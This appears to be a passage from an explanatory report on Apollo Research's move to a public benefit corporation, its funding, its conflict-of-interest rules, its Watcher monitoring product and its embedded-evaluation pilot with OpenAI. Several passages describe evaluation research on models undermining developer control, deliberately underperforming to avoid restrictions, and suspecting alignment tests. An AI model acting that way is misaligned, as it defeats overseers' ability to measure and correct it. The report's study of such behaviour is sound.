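Hobbhahn developed this argument in the essay, which covers profitable products that make advanced AI safer. He compared AI safety to IT security, on which customers spend 5% to 10% as much as on IT as a whole. He also predicted that an organization could usefully spend $10 million to $100 million on computing for automated safety research in 2026 or 2027. Even $10 million is nearly twice the total of Apollo's recorded grants. Hobbhahn thought venture capital could supply such sums faster than philanthropy, and that customers would provide data on failures that researchers could not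 easily get otherwise.

Apollo does need money, given how much time its leaders had spent on fundraising. But an evaluator does not have to be a company. METR, which also does evaluations, is still a nonprofit, according to its *Privacy Notice*. Apollo's case for converting is stronger for Watcher, which needs engineers and customers, than for the research it was already doing.

Apollo Research itself made the main argument against converting. In 2023 it was unsure whether reducing catastrophic risk was fully compatible with a for-profit setup, and it warned that trying to maximize profits from audits or interpretability tools would create "obvious perverse incentives". It promised that if it did become a for-profit, it would legally ensure that it had no obligation to maximize profit. Apollo kept that promise by becoming a public benefit corporation, but it still needs revenue, and its investors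 still expect a return.

Hobbhahn's essay describes how this pressure could work. A company might start by selling safety evaluations to AI developers, who then ask for capability tests and training environments, which are more profitable. Or it might build safety monitors and find that customers will pay more to use them for analyzing performance. At each step, its leaders can tell themselves that the extra income will fund more safety work later. He admitted that he was personally worried about this kind of motivated reasoning, and wrote that the whole case depends on whether lessons from today's products carry over to much more capable systems.

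The essay responds that founders who care about the mission will resist these pressures better than purely commercial founders. That is plausible, but it compares one kind of company with another and doesn't show that a company would resist them as well as a nonprofit. And if leaders can't always recognize their own motivated reasoning, their good intentions are a weak safeguard. Someone outside management needs the power to stop them, and under the published terms one mission director out of three does not have that power.

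Published reactions to the conversion are few, and most are comments on the essay. One reader argued that successful startups usually change direction, so a founder should first find any product that sells and return to safety with more capital. The reader meant this as encouragement, but Hobbhahn had warned about much the same detour. Another reader doubted that PBC status was worth having, since ordinary companies can also justify spending on a mission as good for the long term, and thought the status might put investors off. Someone from Fulcrum Research, another safety startup, replied that no investor had seemed to care when Fulcrum raised its seed round.

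A third reader, who was considering a similar product, asked whether safety monitors might mainly make AI more reliable and therefore more profitable, which would speed up its development. Hobbhahn, who evidently wrote the reply, conceded that good monitors could make commercial AI more useful but thought they were unlikely to advance the most capable models. He said Apollo had considered this before deciding to build monitors and had judged the risk low and the benefits high.

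## Customers, investors and independence

Apollo had paying customers well before it became a company. By its first anniversary, in May 2024, it had income from two commercial contracts. One was presumably its work for the UK's AI Safety Institute. Apollo did not name the other customer. It had also tested OpenAI's service for customizing models before release and advised an AI developer on the part of its safety policy that dealt with deceptive models, and either job could have been the second contract.

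In its 18-month update, Apollo Research (2024) reported closer partnerships with the institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and new ones with Amazon and Microsoft. Not all partnerships involve payment, but some of these probably did. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company offers to pay all its outside assessors, directly or with credits for using its models, and some decline.

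No contract values appear to be public, and confidentiality clauses in OpenAI's contracts may be one reason. OpenAI has published sample clauses from its agreements with outside testers, and these make the terms of the agreement confidential. An evaluator that signed them could not reveal its fee without OpenAI's consent.

Contracts probably brought in much less than grants at first. By the end of 2024, customers and unnamed donors together had supplied perhaps $1.8 million at the highest estimate. There is too little public information to make a similar estimate for 2025 or 2026.

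### The seed round

Apollo raised a seed round, usually a startup's first substantial sale of shares, to pay for product development. The lead investor was 50Y, also called Fifty Years, a San Francisco venture firm that backs young science and technology companies. Juniper Ventures and SAIF, which both specialize in AI safety startups, also invested. Geoff Ralston, a former president of the startup accelerator Y Combinator, set up SAIF. Other investors included Macroscopic Ventures, Common Metal, Ocean Investment and Progress Fund, and the individuals Srikar Varadaraj, Sarah Meyohas and Bryan Johnson.

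Apollo Research said the round was oversubscribed, meaning investors offered more money than it accepted, but did not give the amount. No reliable figure appears to be public. Apollo Research's blog listed no further round through October 2026.

Apollo also did not state in its announcement whether any of the investors owned shares in the companies it evaluates. At least one, Macroscopic Ventures, may have. It appears to be a later name of the Center for Emerging Risk Research, which took part in Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Tallinn and Moskovitz, the two men behind most of Apollo's disclosed donations, also invested in that round, which Tallinn led. It is unclear whether all three still hold their shares. Someone with a stake in Anthropic would gain from a mild report on Claude or a harsh one on a competitor's model. There is no sign that any of them has tried to influence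 Apollo's findings, but readers of those findings would want to know about the stakes.

Venture investors also need a way to get their money back, often by selling the company. The most likely buyers of an evaluator include the developers it evaluates. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a blog post by Mowshowitz (2026), cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying the interpretability company Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. No similar interest in buying Apollo is on record.

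### Watcher

Apollo introduced its monitoring product, Watcher, in February 2026 in *Apollo x Tailscale* (Apollo Research, 2026). Tailscale, a networking company, runs a gateway that collects the records of a customer's AI agents, and Watcher analyzes them for failures. At that point Apollo was offering early access and looking for companies to help develop the product.

By December, Apollo Research described Watcher on its home page as "deployed at scale" and said it handled trillions of tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process, each month. The company identified its customers there only by type, as multinational enterprises and growing companies that build agents. No price or revenue figure appears to be public.

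The token count is a poor guide to how many people use Watcher. One trillion tokens a month could come from 10,000 engineers using 100 million each, or from 1,000 using a billion each. Their agents often reread the same material, and it is unclear whether Apollo counts the repeats. The figure does suggest that Watcher has moved beyond a few trial users.

Watcher could make Apollo more independent of frontier developers, because its customers are mostly companies that use AI agents rather than the few that build the most capable models. But it also gives Apollo a reason to exaggerate risks, because a frightening report about coding agents might annoy the developer but bring in customers for Watcher. This is the opposite of the usual worry, that an evaluator will be too kind to its clients. It is hard to tell whether the two biases would cancel out or affect different reports.

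Apollo's policy work raises a similar problem. Its *Scheming research* includes an article titled "We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments", and Apollo is one of the few organizations that could carry out such assessments. Its argument may well be right, but governments should know that Apollo is also a potential supplier of the assessments it recommends.

OpenAI's sample contract clauses let testers reuse their results for research and teaching, but not commercially. If Apollo's own contracts include this restriction, it can't freely use what it learns from testing for OpenAI in its commercial product, Watcher.

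### The conflict-of-interest policy

In November 2025, eight weeks before it announced the PBC, Apollo published part of its internal policy on conflicts of interest. In Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it argued that evaluators should receive fair compensation. It therefore generally asks the organizations it works for to pay market value, at least until the field develops a better arrangement. It also set out four rules:

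- Apollo does not accept work if the pay depends on the outcome.
- It does not accept "miscellaneous grants or investments" from organizations it evaluates or expects to evaluate.
- Anyone with a financial interest in an organization must stay out of its evaluation.
- Apollo does not accept work that would misrepresent its research or results.

The ban on outcome-based pay matches OpenAI's practice of not tying payment to an assessor's results. This removes the most obvious incentive to soften a report, but Apollo could still lose its next contract over a harsh one, even though the client pays for the current contract in full. A contract covering several models over several years would give better protection, but it is not known whether Apollo has one.

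The ban on other grants is harder to reconcile with Apollo's actions. Soon after Apollo published the policy, the AI Safety Fund announced a grant to it for building "black box scheming monitors", which detect scheming without access to a model's internals. The fund began in 2023 with more than $10 million from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and several philanthropic backers. Apollo had already worked with at least three of the four companies, and by late 2024 it was starting a partnership with Microsoft. The Frontier Model Forum did not publish individual grant sizes, but 11 recipients shared more than $5 million, an average of at least $450,000.

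Apollo can argue that the grant complies with its rule. The money came from a shared fund, so no single developer gave it to Apollo. The fund chose from over 100 proposals, which it had requested in late 2024, a year before Apollo published the policy. But the companies that Apollo evaluates had ties to the fund's management. The Meridian Institute, an outside organization, ran the fund at first, but announced in June 2025 that it was closing down. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of companies that Apollo evaluates, founded by the same four developers, then took over and was managing the grant when it was announced.

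Apollo's rule is meant to stop developers from winning an evaluator's goodwill with money unrelated to a specific job. A grant from a pool that those developers partly fund and ultimately manage comes close to that, even if it fits the rule's wording. The grant is more awkward because its subject, monitoring for scheming, is also the basis of Apollo's commercial product. A short public explanation of how Apollo applied the rule would settle much of this, but none appears to exist.

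The recusal rule works best for an obvious case, such as a former OpenAI employee who still owns OpenAI shares. It does not cover investors and donors, who take no part in evaluations. It also cannot deal with shares in Apollo itself. Startup employees usually own some of their employer's equity, and if Apollo's do, everyone on an evaluation team gains when an important client stays.

### The pilot inside OpenAI

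The fourth rule, on misrepresentation, matters most when a client can restrict what an evaluator sees and publishes. In November 2026 OpenAI brought in Apollo, METR, Goodfire and the nonprofit research lab Transluce for embedded evaluations, in which outside evaluators work within a developer, ideally with access close to an employee's. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols on conflict-of-interest disclosures, publication and disputes.

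Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's part as a four-month assessment by a team of six. The team is studying whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the company's control over them or their successors. It is examining whether training encourages this, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether anyone could detect it from the models' reasoning.

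OpenAI probably pays Apollo for the work, since Apollo's policy is to charge and OpenAI's is to offer payment, but the fee does not appear to be public. Six people working for four months is two person-years, which would cost Apollo $300,000 to $500,000 at the rates it quoted to donors in 2023, and probably more at today's salaries. OpenAI also supplies computing and tools.

Apollo will write two public reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if it is evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but can't ask for a finding to be removed only because it is unfavorable. Apollo may tell readers how the removals affect its conclusions. It can't publish what OpenAI employees say in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

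These terms are better for Apollo than OpenAI's sample clauses from 2025, which required testers to get written approval before publishing anything. Even so, a reader might learn that OpenAI removed the evidence for a conclusion but have no way to judge whether the conclusion was sound.

The access is also narrower than Apollo wanted. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised evaluators "employee-like access". That month, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that outside testers needed access equivalent to an employee's, because some of the worst risks can arise inside a company long before it releases a model. A day later, its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that embedded evaluations might achieve little if evaluators lacked access, resources or influence over decisions.

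In the pilot, Apollo's evaluators can speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else contacts them, they have to involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the outside assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where employees discuss their work. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to more people and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

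By early December, Apollo and OpenAI were publicly disagreeing about the scope. Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assignment as "one part of one model's training". EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) adds that Apollo had already said the terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI called Meinke's account a mischaracterization. Both articles are from small outlets, and without the agreement itself it is impossible to say who is right about what OpenAI promised.

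The dispute is some of the best evidence that Apollo is willing to criticize a client. Meinke complained less than three weeks after the announcement, when Apollo could still lose most of the pilot and possibly future work. But Apollo could only complain, since OpenAI decides what the pilot's participants see. OpenAI also benefits from having the pilot, whatever its scope. Mowshowitz notes that the company presented the program as fulfilling commitments it had made under the White House Accord.

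### Paying for outside evaluation

Financial auditing is the usual model for a paid evaluator. Companies pay the firms that check their accounts, and few people think charities should pay instead. Similarly, donors who pay for tests of OpenAI's models subsidize one of the richest companies in the industry. Income from fees can also rise with the number of models that need testing.

But financial auditors have legal support that Apollo lacks. Companies listed in the United States must be audited. A committee of independent directors hires the auditor, and a regulator inspects the audit firms. Apollo mostly works by invitation from a handful of companies, and any of them can decline to invite it again. It also does research with OpenAI. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes evaluations the two developed together and tests of a method for reducing scheming.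 The work gives Apollo valuable experience, but Apollo may later have to judge safeguards it helped to study. Its home page also carries praise from OpenAI's chief scientist and one of its co-founders, which would look odd on an audit firm's website.

Losing access could hurt Apollo more than losing a fee. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives an example from the tests of GPT-5.5. Apollo tested whether the model would deliberately do badly when high scores might lead to restrictions on it, and the model still answered correctly. This result is less reassuring because the model's written reasoning showed signs of suspecting an alignment test in 52% of those samples. Apollo could see this only because OpenAI let it read the reasoning.

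An evaluator that refuses payment from a developer still depends on it for access. Transluce takes no money from OpenAI for its six-week pilot, only computing, equipment and workspace. Under the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI approves Transluce's staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but an unredacted report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

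METR, still a nonprofit, is the closest comparison. It has said in the past that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it uses free access and computing credits from them. Its 2024 tax return, summarized in ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, is consistent with that policy, since 99.7% of its $13.6 million in revenue came from donations and none came from services. It spent $8.2 million that year. METR raised more than two and a half times as much in 2024 as Apollo's disclosed grants for 2023 and 2024 combined.

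METR has grown on donations, but Apollo's difficulties with fundraising suggest that donors might not have supported a second organization on that scale. METR also relies on developers' goodwill. In its pilot at OpenAI, it can set its own priorities, but only within one training run and with the access that OpenAI agrees to.

| Evaluator | Payment from developers it assesses | Help in kind |
|---|---|---|
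| Apollo | Generally asks for a market fee | Computing and tools for the OpenAI pilot |
| METR | No income from services in 2024 | Free model access and computing credits |
| Transluce | None for the OpenAI pilot | Computing, equipment and workspace |
| AVERI | Refuses cash from frontier developers and their executives | Credits from six AI companies |

AVERI, an organization that works on AI auditing, accepts credits from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Credits are less of a temptation than cash because they can't pay salaries, but an evaluator that needs them still depends on the companies that supply them.

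Miles Brundage of AVERI has suggested that the industry could finance audits through a common fund. If developers had to contribute and an independent body chose the evaluators, a company could not punish a critical report by taking its business elsewhere. The company could still restrict the evaluator's access unless the law or the fund's rules prevented this. The AI Safety Fund pooled money, but contributions were voluntary and control passed to the developers' own association.
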